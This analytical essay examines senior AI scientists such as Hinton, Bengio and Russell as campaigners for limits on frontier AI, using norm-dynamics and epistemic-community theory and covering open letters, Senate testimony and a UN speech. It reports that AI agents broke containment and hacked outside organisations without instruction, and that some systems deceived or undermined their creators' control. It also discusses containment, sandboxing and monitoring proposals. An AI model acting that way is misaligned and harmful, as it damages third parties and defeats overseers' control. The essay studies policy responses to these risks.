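# Senior AI scientists as campaigners for limits on advanced AI, and the basis of their authority

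## Norm entrepreneurs, expert communities and the scientists concerned

Since 2023, senior computer scientists have pressed governments to restrict frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. Several of them did the research behind those systems. Geoffrey Hinton, whom journalists often call a "godfather" of the field, left Google in 2023 to talk about the dangers, as CBS News reported in *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google*. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, took the same concerns to the UN Security Council in September 2026. Their central fear is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Both men have called for international oversight of AI and backed a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual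 tasks.

Few ministers, and fewer voters, can check such warnings for themselves, so they have to decide whether to believe the scientists who give them. Skill in building neural networks does not obviously qualify someone to design treaties, and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the alarm is misplaced. This raises the questions of why anyone should defer to these scientists on policy and when people stop deferring. Political scientists have studied versions of these questions for decades, in research on how campaigners change the conduct of states and why governments listen to experts.

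### The Turing Award and the people

Much of the campaigners' standing comes from the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, which has no Nobel Prize. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, has given the award every year since 1966. Intel began to fund it in 2002 and Google joined in 2007, according to the University of St Andrews' *Turing Award*, and the prize money reached $1 million in 2014. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Congratulations to 2025 ACM A.M. Turing Award Recipients* names Google as the current sponsor. Google builds frontier AI, so it is funding an award that lends weight to calls for restricting that technology.

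Eighty-one people have received the Turing Award, most recently Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard, the founders of quantum information science. CAIDA's *ACM A.M. Turing Award Recognizes Pioneers of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the ACM chose Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton the year before for their work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Most of the 81 won for work with little connection to AI, such as programming languages, databases or the Ethernet standard, so the award alone does not show that a recipient knows how a modern AI model behaves. Five recipients are prominent in the dispute over limits on AI: Hinton, Bengio, Andrew Yao and Judea Pearl, who have joined public warnings, and LeCun, who rejects them.

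Hinton began graduate work at the University of Edinburgh in 1972, studying neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. The approach was then in disrepute (Communications of the ACM, *Neural Net Worth*), but he stayed with it until it became the basis of the AI industry. He won the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics (EconoTimes, *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*). He puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20% (Constantin 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

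Bengio founded Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and in 2025 LawZero, a non-profit aiming to build advanced AI that is safe and trustworthy by design. *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the governments of Canada and Germany have given LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars. He has also chaired the International AI Safety Report, a government-commissioned survey of the scientific evidence. His alarm is fairly recent. In an open letter to fellow researchers, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), he admits that he played down the arguments for alarm for years, until the release of ChatGPT made that impossible.

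LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta and now has his own company, AMI Labs. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) describes him as the only one of the three 2018 Turing Award winners who is not deeply concerned. LeCun blames recent incidents on poor design and oversight.

Stuart Russell joined the University of California, Berkeley, in 1986 and, with Peter Norvig, wrote the textbook from which a large share of the world's AI students learned the subject. Unlike Hinton and Bengio, he has never won the Turing Award. His book *Human Compatible*, on how to keep control of machines more capable than people, came out in 2019, well before they changed their minds about the risks of advanced AI.

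Neither Yao nor Pearl built the neural networks now in dispute. Yao won the Turing Award in 2000 for work on the theory of computation, including cryptography and the generation of random-looking numbers. He moved from Princeton to Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2004, and his signature matters partly because Chinese officials can easily dismiss a warning signed only by Western scientists. Pearl, of the University of California, Los Angeles, won in 2011 for a calculus that lets computers reason about probability and about cause and effect.

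### How a norm takes hold

These scientists want from governments what international relations scholars call a new norm, a shared standard of how actors, here mainly states and companies, ought to behave. The standard account of where norms come from is Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), which draws mainly on the campaigns for women's suffrage and for laws of war. They stress the word "ought". Someone who breaks a norm meets disapproval and feels a need to explain, so researchers can detect the norm by looking for the explanations. In their example, the US government took trouble to justify its use of land mines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to do if no norm against mines had been forming.

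In their scheme, a successful norm goes through three stages. The first is emergence, when norm entrepreneurs, the people or bodies promoting a new norm, try to persuade governments one at a time to adopt it. If they win over enough governments, a cascade follows, in which those governments press the rest to join through praise, censure and sometimes sanctions. The rest give in because they want to look legitimate, belong and be well thought of. The last stage is internalisation, when people take the norm for granted. Hardly anyone now debates, for example, whether women should vote or whether armies may shoot medics.

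The tipping point is the stage between emergence and cascade at which enough important states have adopted a norm that others begin to follow. Finnemore and Sikkink found that it rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. Twenty states, roughly a third of those then in existence, had adopted women's suffrage by 1930, more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848. About forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, many without pressure from a domestic movement. The ban on anti-personnel land mines spread faster. Sixty states supported it by May 1997, and 124 had accepted the treaty by the end of that year.

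Whether a norm cascades depends on which states adopt it as well as how many. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical mainly when the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. A promise to give up land mines achieves little if the country making it neither produces nor uses them. Britain and France produced them, and their decision to support the ban in mid-1997 probably helped set off the cascade. A state can also be critical because of its moral stature, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. A norm can spread without unanimous support, as the land mine ban did even though the United States stayed out of the treaty. For frontier AI, the critical states would be those whose companies build it, above all the United States and China, and a cascade would be doubtful if either stayed out.

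All this generalises from a handful of campaigns that mostly succeeded. Finnemore and Sikkink call their hypotheses about tipping tentative, and concede that nobody had explained why tipping happens or how to predict it. They also insist that many norms never reach a tipping point. The temperance movement against alcohol never reached one, although it was powerful and many of its organisers also campaigned for women's suffrage or against slavery.

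A norm usually needs a norm entrepreneur and an organisational platform, the institution from which the entrepreneur speaks, to emerge. Finnemore and Sikkink's main example is Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker. After seeing the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859, Dunant wanted armies to treat the wounded, and the people who cared for them, as neutrals. Commanders of the time saw captured doctors and medical supplies as spoils of war, so Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade them that sparing the wounded was compatible with winning. He helped to found the organisation that became the International Committee of the Red Cross, and through it promoted a treaty, the first Geneva Convention. After the treaty, the committee helped states to teach the rules to their soldiers, collected reports of violations and published them to shame the violators.

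Dunant and his colleagues built their platform to promote their norm. Other entrepreneurs work from existing institutions, whose other business affects what they can promote. At the World Bank, for example, staff economists resisted projects to meet basic human needs because they could not quantify many of the benefits. Platforms also differ in the tools they offer. A large international organisation may have money and leverage to use on weak states, but a campaign group facing a powerful state has neither and must rely on information and on access to the press and officials. The AI scientists are mostly in the campaign group's position. They speak from universities and non-profits such as LawZero, through open letters and occasionally in a UN chamber, and none of these can compel the US or Chinese government to do anything.

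The scientists have a further handicap. Finnemore and Sikkink cite an argument Sikkink had made with Margaret Keck that norms against bodily harm to innocent people spread especially well across countries, above all when the chain from cause to injury is short. Land mines fit this description almost perfectly, and the campaign against them made heavy use of photographs of the injured, which people could understand without a specialist's help. A future AI system that escapes human control fits it badly because, although the harm might be enormous, the chain of causes is long and experts dispute several of its links. Campaigners on AI must first convince people that the mechanism is real, and for that they depend on a kind of authority that Dunant did not need.

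### Why governments turn to experts

Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on experts in international policy, gave the best-known description of that kind of authority. Its holders form what he calls an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised competence in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. They may come from several disciplines, and they need not be natural scientists. Four features bind them:

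- a shared set of values, which gives them a reason to act on social problems at all;
- shared causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their domain, from which they work out how a given policy would lead to a given result;
- shared notions of validity, that is, common standards for judging what counts as good evidence;
- a common policy enterprise, a set of practices directed at particular problems in the conviction that human welfare will gain.

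One of his examples is the scientists who worked to protect the ozone layer. Their authority came from their knowledge of atmospheric chemistry. Governments had to respond to a suspected threat to a layer of gas seven to fifteen miles up, which ministers could not inspect themselves.

Haas argues that governments listen to such people because of uncertainty. In ordinary politics, officials know roughly what they want and who their allies are. Sometimes, though, they lack the facts about a problem or the general knowledge to foresee where their options would lead, and they often don't notice this until a crisis. Established routines then stop working, and officials may not know which policy would serve their own interests. Experts can explain the causes, trace how action in one area will disturb another, help a government work out its interests, and draft the policy. If governments hire them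 to carry it out, their influence can last well beyond the crisis. In Haas's study of Mediterranean pollution, as Finnemore and Sikkink summarise it, ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies for the clean-up and then to staff them with like-minded ecologists.

Haas acknowledges that some officials consult experts to justify a decision they have already made, or to have someone to blame if it goes wrong. He also cites research that found scientists' influence on American policy to be slight and short-lived. He observes that politics tends to settle the matter when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions. Mai'a Cross, who later studied expert communities, has set out conditions under which their influence is strong or weak.

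Haas's definition distinguishes an epistemic community from an interest group and from a profession. An interest group also has shared aims, but its members do not rest their case on an agreed body of knowledge. Under Haas's demanding test, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if findings undermined their causal beliefs, while an interest group would carry on. In the history of whaling, he contrasts the biologists who studied whales with the industry's managers and with the environmental lobby. A profession has the common knowledge but lacks the shared values and policy aim. Economists as a whole are a profession, and Keynesians might be an epistemic community within it. By the same reasoning, AI researchers are a profession, and the scientists who warn about AI could at most be an epistemic community within it. LeCun's dissent does not rule this out, but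 it means that they cannot speak for the profession.

Haas set out to explain when experts have influence, and he says that he does not assess whether their advice is correct. An expert community can be wrong even if its members agree and it persuades every government that matters.

### Claiming both roles

Norm entrepreneurs persuade people about what ought to be done, while governments trust expert communities to establish the facts. Finnemore and Sikkink state that the entrepreneur's ultimate aim is to change views of what is good and appropriate, and that facts only help with this. Dunant did not need to know more about war than the generals, whereas the ozone scientists had to know more about the atmosphere than the ministers. The two roles overlap somewhat, since Haas includes values and a policy aim in his definition of an expert community. But people follow an entrepreneur because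 they come to share a moral judgement, and defer to an expert because they accept that they cannot judge the matter themselves.

Senior AI scientists claim both kinds of authority, often within a few minutes. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, published on 23 September 2026, Bengio began with the factual claims that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped containment in recent months and launched coordinated cyberattacks, and that the companies building the most powerful systems had no convincing technical solution. He then told the Council that it faced an unprecedented threat and had to act. An engineer could check the statements about the agents. Whether the companies have a convincing solution is a matter of expert judgement, and LeCun disagrees with Bengio about it. The call to act also rests on values, including how much economic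 and military advantage a country should give up for safety.

The same mixture appears in an open letter of 13 October 2026, in which Hinton, Bengio and some 400 others asked for an international body to standardise the containment of AI systems and record containment failures. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed it, told the Canadian technology news site BetaKit that the signers were worried "as scientists" about models breaking containment during testing (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Computer scientists are the right people to ask how containment fails, but they are much less qualified by their training to judge whether a new international body would respond better than national regulators or the courts, a question on which a diplomat or a lawyer may know more.

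Holding both roles can help a campaign, because people who trust Hinton on neural networks may extend some of that trust to his views on regulation. But it also lets opponents of the policy describe the expert as a campaigner and discount the science along with the politics. LeCun has already tried this on part of the field. He told Forlini that many people who work on AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and specified that he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement whose members have long worried about AI.

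## Letters, testimony and speeches from 2023 to 2026

Where senior AI scientists speak has a good deal to do with whether they come across as experts or as campaigners. In an open letter, their names may appear beside those of musicians and chief executives. Senate committees and scientific journals are more selective about who takes part, and they give scientists room to explain their reasons. Since March 2023 the scientists have used all these channels, increasingly asking governments to restrain AI companies rather than asking the companies to restrain themselves.

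### Four open letters

The campaign first drew wide attention at the end of March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has worked on extreme risks from technology since 2014, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, the signers called on AI companies to immediately pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They argued that the companies were racing to build "ever more powerful digital minds" that even their creators could not understand, predict or reliably control.

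According to *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The other signers first heard of the letter when the institute asked them to sign. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signers at the launch, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Hinton, who still worked at Google, did not sign, and neither did the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, whose companies would have had to stop work.

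If the companies would not agree quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Their other requests to policymakers, reprinted in EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*, included a system for auditing and certifying AI, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

The institute spent the following days answering specific objections to the letter. When asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, it suggested limiting the total computation used to train a model, which most researchers accept as a fair proxy for the model's power. Some people feared that other countries would catch up, and the institute replied that six months was too short for that. When some signers publicly qualified their support, it said it had not expected them to agree with every word. The letter depended on its signers for authority,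 but it had leaked before the launch and, embarrassingly, pranksters had added the names of people who never signed.

None of the companies paused. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence whose signers agree that reducing the danger of human extinction by AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies. The Center said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted those who were worried to know how many others were too.

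Hinton, who had left Google by then, and Bengio head the list of signers, followed by the chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Russell, the Chinese researchers Ya-Qin Zhang and Yi Zeng, Bill Gates and the singer Grimes also signed. The Center sorts the signers into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and it put Joseph Sifakis, who won the Turing Award in 2007, in the second group. The organisers evidently did not treat the award alone as proof of expertise in AI.

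In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, almost as short but with a much stronger demand. Its signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and controllably. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did people with no claim to technical knowledge, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the total number of signers at 50,000.

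Here the institute spoke in the name of several groups, not only scientists. Anthony Aguirre, its co-founder, complained that the companies' race was out of step with what the public wanted, what scientists thought safe and what religious leaders felt was right, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI experts, politicians urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). But the text gives scientists a special power that amounts to a veto, because the ban could not end without their agreement. It does not specify who would count as a scientist or how broad that agreement would have to be.

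Academics, rather than a campaign group, wrote *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), published on 13 October. David Lie told BetaKit that he and his colleagues drafted it after talking to people in AI and computer security. They were reacting to a series of incidents that The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) recounts. Over the summer, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up, without any human telling them to. Anthropic, Meta and Google then admitted that their models had broken into other organisations.

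The letter has 420 signers, and Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that they come from 34 countries. They made three recommendations:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should immediately adopt strong containment systems, and should at first keep such models disconnected from the internet.
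- Governments and experts should set up an international body to standardise ways of giving models more access safely, and to keep a record of containment failures.
- Organisations should report every security incident that involves such a failure to the body, and the reports should eventually become public.

A month earlier, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed an accord at the White House committing them to voluntary safety measures with no formal means of enforcement. The scientists thought voluntary commitments were inadequate.

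The drafters allowed for two explanations of the incidents. The models may have had goals that their developers did not intend, which is a problem of alignment. The companies may instead have neglected standard security practice, in which case stronger "sandboxes", the closed environments in which engineers test risky software, would have prevented the trouble. The letter's signers want work on both problems. That made it easier for people outside the usual AI-risk debates to join, such as the Stanford cryptographer Dan Boneh and Ron Deibert of the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital spying. LeCun did not sign, as Reuters notes, even though the second explanation is close to his own.

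### Vague and specific texts

The four texts differ most in how easily anyone could tell whether the signers had got what they asked for.

| Text | Demand | Who was to act | How one could tell that the demand had been met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4 | AI companies, or failing them governments | No company trains a model above an agreed amount of computation |
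| Extinction statement, May 2023 | A global priority for reducing the risk | Nobody in particular | No clear test |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A prohibition with two conditions for lifting it | Nobody in particular, though only governments could do it | Laws or a treaty forbid the work; no clear test for lifting the ban |
| Containment letter, October 2026 | Offline testing by default, an international body and incident reports | Organisations with cyber-capable models, and governments | The models are offline, the body exists and it receives reports |

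The two texts from 2023 show the trade-off best, since they came out only two months apart. The heads of the three leading companies did not sign the letter, which would have stopped their work, but they did sign the later sentence, which required nothing definite of them and which they could support while training larger models. In return, the Center could show that the people building the technology, and not only its critics, took the risk of extinction seriously. Agreement that a problem is grave helps a campaign at an early stage, but it gives ministers no guidance on what to do.

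A campaign may also try to avoid the trade-off by setting a deadline and leaving the content for later. In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, about 200 people, including AI researchers and former presidents and ministers, called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. According to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, their letter didn't demand concrete next steps but suggested possible ones, such as governments drafting the lines and scientists publishing standards that others could verify.

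Signature totals do not always follow the trade-off. The superintelligence statement is more demanding than the extinction statement but has far more signatures, partly because the institute collected names from the general public, while the containment letter represents only scientists. Most signers also gave up nothing by supporting a ban on superintelligence, since it did not yet exist in 2025, whereas a laboratory that keeps its models offline immediately loses time and money.

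Even the containment letter is specific only about engineering. Its signers say, for example, that models should be disconnected from the internet by default. They say little about institutions, and do not explain who would govern the international body, what it could do to a company that hid an incident, or how it would get the United States and China to join.

### A paper in *Science*

Twenty-five experts published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science* on 20 May 2024, the day before governments met in Seoul for their second summit on AI safety. SciTechDaily's *Leading AI Scientists Warn of Unleashing Risks Beyond Human Control* lists them all, starting with Bengio, Hinton and Yao. The list also includes Russell and two famous names from outside computing, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had died that spring.

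The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* reports that the authors asked governments for expert bodies that could act fast and had far more money. The US AI Safety Institute then had $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, had $6.7 billion. The authors also wanted developers to show that their systems could not cause harm, using "safety cases" like those required in aviation, so that the burden of proof would no longer lie with the public. They thought governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, and to halt it.

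They also answered the objection that nobody knows how fast AI will advance. They proposed that governments write rules in advance that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. A minister who adopted such rules would not have to decide today whether Hinton or LeCun is right about the future, although someone would still have to choose the capability milestones and measure whether AI had reached them.

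The university called the article an "expert consensus paper" and said that such a large, international group of experts had never before agreed on priorities for policymakers. The word "consensus" is generous, since it covers only the co-authors, who do not include LeCun. The group was endorsing proposals already in circulation. TIME observed that the recommendations in an earlier draft, released in autumn 2023, closely matched the most popular policies in a survey of experts that May. Russell told the magazine that the group had wanted to offer clear thinking "reasonably free of influence from vested interests", and that governments, unlike a few months before, now understood that the risks were real. The draft brought heavy press coverage and calls for action, according to the Vector Institute's *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper*.

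Hinton and Bengio used the form again on 28 September 2026, with different co-authors. Huxiu's *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes a paper on whether automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems help build better ones at an increasing pace. The co-authors included Andrew Barto, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The group conceded that its evidence was preliminary and that shortages of computing power or data might slow the process. Including two senior company figures meant the group could draw on inside knowledge but could no longer claim the distance from vested interests that Russell had claimed in 2023.

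### Meetings between Chinese and Western scientists

Most of the open letters came from Western organisations, and a limit on frontier AI that China rejected would not hold for long. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the scientists' main attempt to address this problem. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023, just before the British government's AI safety summit. Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, is now at Tsinghua University. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that takes no money from AI companies, supports the series.

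At the meetings in Beijing and Venice, the scientists spent the first day discussing the risks and possible remedies and writing a joint statement. The next day they presented it in person to officials and other influential people, a step that an open letter does not include. Chinese scientists had also helped write the statement before anyone asked a Chinese official to accept it.

The Beijing meeting, in March 2024, produced the firmest text. The participants wanted to ban the development of AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human help, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. The 25 signers included Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Russell, as well as the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, two of China's leading AI developers. People in industry evidently found it easier to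 rule out systems that nobody was openly selling than to agree to stop training. By the summer of 2026, models from four American companies had hacked outside organisations, which is close to what the Beijing group wanted to ban.

In Venice that September, the group made more specific recommendations, which Gardels printed in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. States would create an international body that would begin with modest measures, such as a register of models and "tripwires" that set off stricter scrutiny. Developers would have to show their own governments that a system would not cross the red lines. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay into funds for independent safety research, which should eventually grow to a third of all spending on AI research and development. The scientists also suggested that AI engineers should owe the public a personal duty of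 care, as doctors and lawyers do.

Gardels called this the first consensus of its kind between leading scientists of East and West, and likened the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. His praise should be discounted somewhat, because he co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the meeting, and because the Beijing group had reached its own consensus six months earlier. Still, a definition of a dangerous system shared by Chinese and American signers is useful to diplomats, who would otherwise have to negotiate one first.

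Hinton, Yao and Russell met again in Shanghai in July 2025 to discuss deception by AI systems. They and their colleagues stated that some systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They asked for mandatory safety testing, red lines that outsiders could verify and an international body to coordinate the standards, then made their case to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. It is hard to judge how much the officials took from such meetings. The organisers report that officials at the 2024 meeting in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", but they do not name the officials, and expressing enthusiasm does not commit a government to act.

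### Testimony and a closed briefing in the US Senate

Bengio and Russell testified on 25 July 2023 to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The third witness was Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. Witnesses at such hearings submit written statements and then take questions in public, which opens their reasoning to challenge in a way that signing a one-sentence statement does not.

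Bengio told the senators that he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it might arrive within a few years or a couple of decades. He asked for domestic regulation coordinated with rules abroad, much more safety research, and work on defences against AI systems that escape control, to be done in secure laboratories overseen by several countries. Russell wanted a new regulatory agency and some plain prohibitions. For instance, he said people should always be able to find out whether they are dealing with a machine, and operators should have to shut down any system that copies itself or breaks into other computers. Both men were asking lawmakers for legislation, whereas the pause letter four months earlier had appealed first to the companies.

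Hinton spoke to senators behind closed doors on 16 September 2026. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, had invited members of both parties to discuss what he called the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. The other speakers were Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face, according to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Senators can ask naive or politically awkward questions more freely in private, but critics cannot check what the experts told them.

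Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a report for HuffPost's Greek edition, reports that Hinton warned as he left the meeting that perhaps a year remained to set limits. In an interview on 6 October, which Huxiu summarised, Hinton was a little more hopeful about politics than before, but he pointed out that senators who choose to attend such a briefing already worry more than their colleagues and do not represent Congress. He also liked an idea he had picked up at the briefing, that companies should have to prove a frontier model is safe before release, as drug makers do for the FDA.

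### Bengio at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, a week after the Senate briefing, Bengio addressed the UN Security Council. That week, the Secretary-General and the leaders of many countries were calling for control of frontier AI. The United States and China both have permanent seats and a veto on the Council, so Bengio could put his case to the two most important governments at once.

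He named three global threats: catastrophic misuse (for example by terrorists), concentration of power, and loss of control. He mainly asked states to agree that no company or country should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and to deploy. Governments would license frontier AI, as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and require developers to carry liability insurance. He also asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Three weeks later, he and 400 others made a similar request in the containment letter.

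Bengio spent much of the speech answering doubts he expected from his audience. Many people suspect that companies advertise the dangers of their products to make them sound powerful. Bengio told the Council that he understood this distrust, but that many independent experts had confirmed how the AI agents behaved. He also rejected the companies' argument that competition gives them no choice. The race "is not a law of nature", he argued, because the companies create it by their own decisions. Yet a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not, which is a reason to bind all of them at once, as Bengio asked. He told the Council not to count on the companies to slow down voluntarily.

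### Nuclear war, pandemics and a car in the fog

Campaigners frame an issue by choosing the comparisons through which an audience first understands it. The choice matters more for AI than it did for land mines, because there are no photographs of the injury that the scientists fear most. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement placed the risk from AI alongside the familiar dangers of nuclear war and pandemics. Governments already spend heavily on preventing nuclear war and preparing for pandemics, and voters accept that they should. A reader can quickly see how much the signers think is at stake without knowing anything about neural networks.

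The comparison doesn't show how likely the danger is. People have seen what a nuclear bomb or a virus does to a city, but nobody has seen an AI system threaten the species, and that threat is what is in dispute. Participants in the Beijing dialogue recalled that scientists and governments had cooperated to avert nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War, and argued that humanity needed to coordinate again. Anyone who accepts this parallel will find treaties and inspections a natural remedy. But inspectors can look for uranium and missile silos, whereas developers can copy an AI model's files in minutes.

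When the scientists argue for ordinary regulation, they compare AI to more familiar products and industries. Bengio has cited medicines and aircraft, and Hinton the FDA. When the *Science* paper came out, Russell said there are "more regulations on sandwich shops than there are on AI companies". Such comparisons suggest that the scientists are asking only for the kind of rules other industries have long followed. They suit a finished product better than a training run, though, because a developer may not know what a model can do until it has trained it.

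Bengio often compares humanity's situation to a car speeding blindly into dense fog, and he told the diplomats on the Council that his children and grandson are in the car beside him. He then described a mother in Shanghai and a father in Chicago who want the same things for their children. The family details make a remote danger personal, and the two cities present it as a danger that Chinese and American listeners share.

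Sceptics can ask Bengio to prove that AI will cause extinction, which he cannot do. His comparison to driving in fog avoids the need for proof, because poor visibility is reason enough for a driver to slow down. It thus turns the experts' uncertainty, and even their disagreement, into an argument for caution. The comparison persuades only people who accept that the dangers ahead are hard to see and that slowing down does little harm compared with a disaster. LeCun, who attributes the recent incidents to faulty engineering, would presumably reply that the faults are visible and that engineers can repair them. Others would object that slower AI development would delay medical treatments.

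Hinton also used a car analogy in the October interview, but he compared regulation to a steering wheel rather than to brakes. He thinks AI is too useful and too profitable to stop, so governments should use rules, taxes and incentives to guide its development. A year earlier, he had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. The two positions are compatible if the ban covers only superintelligence and regulation guides the rest of AI, but a politician who hears only the steering wheel analogy will come away with a milder message than one who reads the statement.

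## Scientific standing as a ground for trust, and where it stops

Most people who hear Hinton's warnings could not follow the research that made him famous, but they can find out what other scientists think of it. While most AI researchers were trying to build intelligence from logic and hand-written rules, he helped show that neural networks could learn through backpropagation, a method that works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. In 2012 he and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet, a network that broke records for recognising images, and Google bought the company they formed around it, according to National Academies' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026).

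Prizes and citation counts let outsiders rely on the judgement of people who can assess a scientist's work. A prize committee compares a scientist with others in the field. A citation count, the number of times other papers refer to a scientist's work, is a cruder sign of how many researchers found it useful. Campaigners emphasize both. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) told journalists that the signers included three Turing Award winners, writers of the standard textbooks and the two most cited computer scientists, Hinton and Bengio. Hinton and Bengio were also two of the three Turing winners, and the third, Martin Hellman, had won for cryptography. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* introduced Bengio as the world's most cited AI scientist. Jamieson and McNutt, in *Safeguarding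 the Norms and Values of Science*, judge that the signers' credentials made the risk more credible.

### Goldman's five tests

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. Goldman separates being an expert from having a reputation as one. A real expert holds a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and can use them to answer new questions, whereas a reputation only requires that people think so. He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

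- The arguments that the experts give. A novice usually cannot check the premises, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. This is a delicate test, because a practised debater can look better informed than he is.
- Agreement from other experts. A second expert's support adds something only if she would have been less likely to give it had the claim been false, so a guru's disciples add nothing (see "Signatures, surveys and the question of expert consensus").
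- Credentials and other ratings by "meta-experts", people qualified to judge the experts.
- Interests and biases. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors (see "Warnings against one's own interest, and the effect of company ties").
- Track record, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence of all (see "Past predictions as a reason to discount warnings").

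A novice can use an expert's track record because some statements that only an expert can judge today will later be plain to everyone. Goldman's example is a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Only someone with the right training can predict it now, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Hinton's long commitment to neural networks is a record of this kind, since anyone can now see that they work. The same is not true of his forecasts, and Constantin reported that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, has attacked them.

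Comparing the scientists' arguments helps less, because Hinton and LeCun both explain themselves fluently, and a listener who cannot judge claims about neural networks will struggle to tell which of them has answered the other.

### What the awards certify

Hinton and Bengio's credentials are as strong as anyone's in computing, so their fear of the technology can't be put down to not understanding it. According to *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a post on an online forum, few experts in modern machine learning had endorsed the worries of AI safety researchers before Hinton and Bengio did, and this had been one of the main criticisms of the movement.

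But credentials cannot settle a dispute between laureates. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award signed the extinction statement and the third, LeCun, did not. Anyone who believes Hinton because of that award has the same reason to believe LeCun. Hinton also has a Nobel Prize, but he won it for the same line of research, so it adds little evidence about his judgement beyond the Turing Award.

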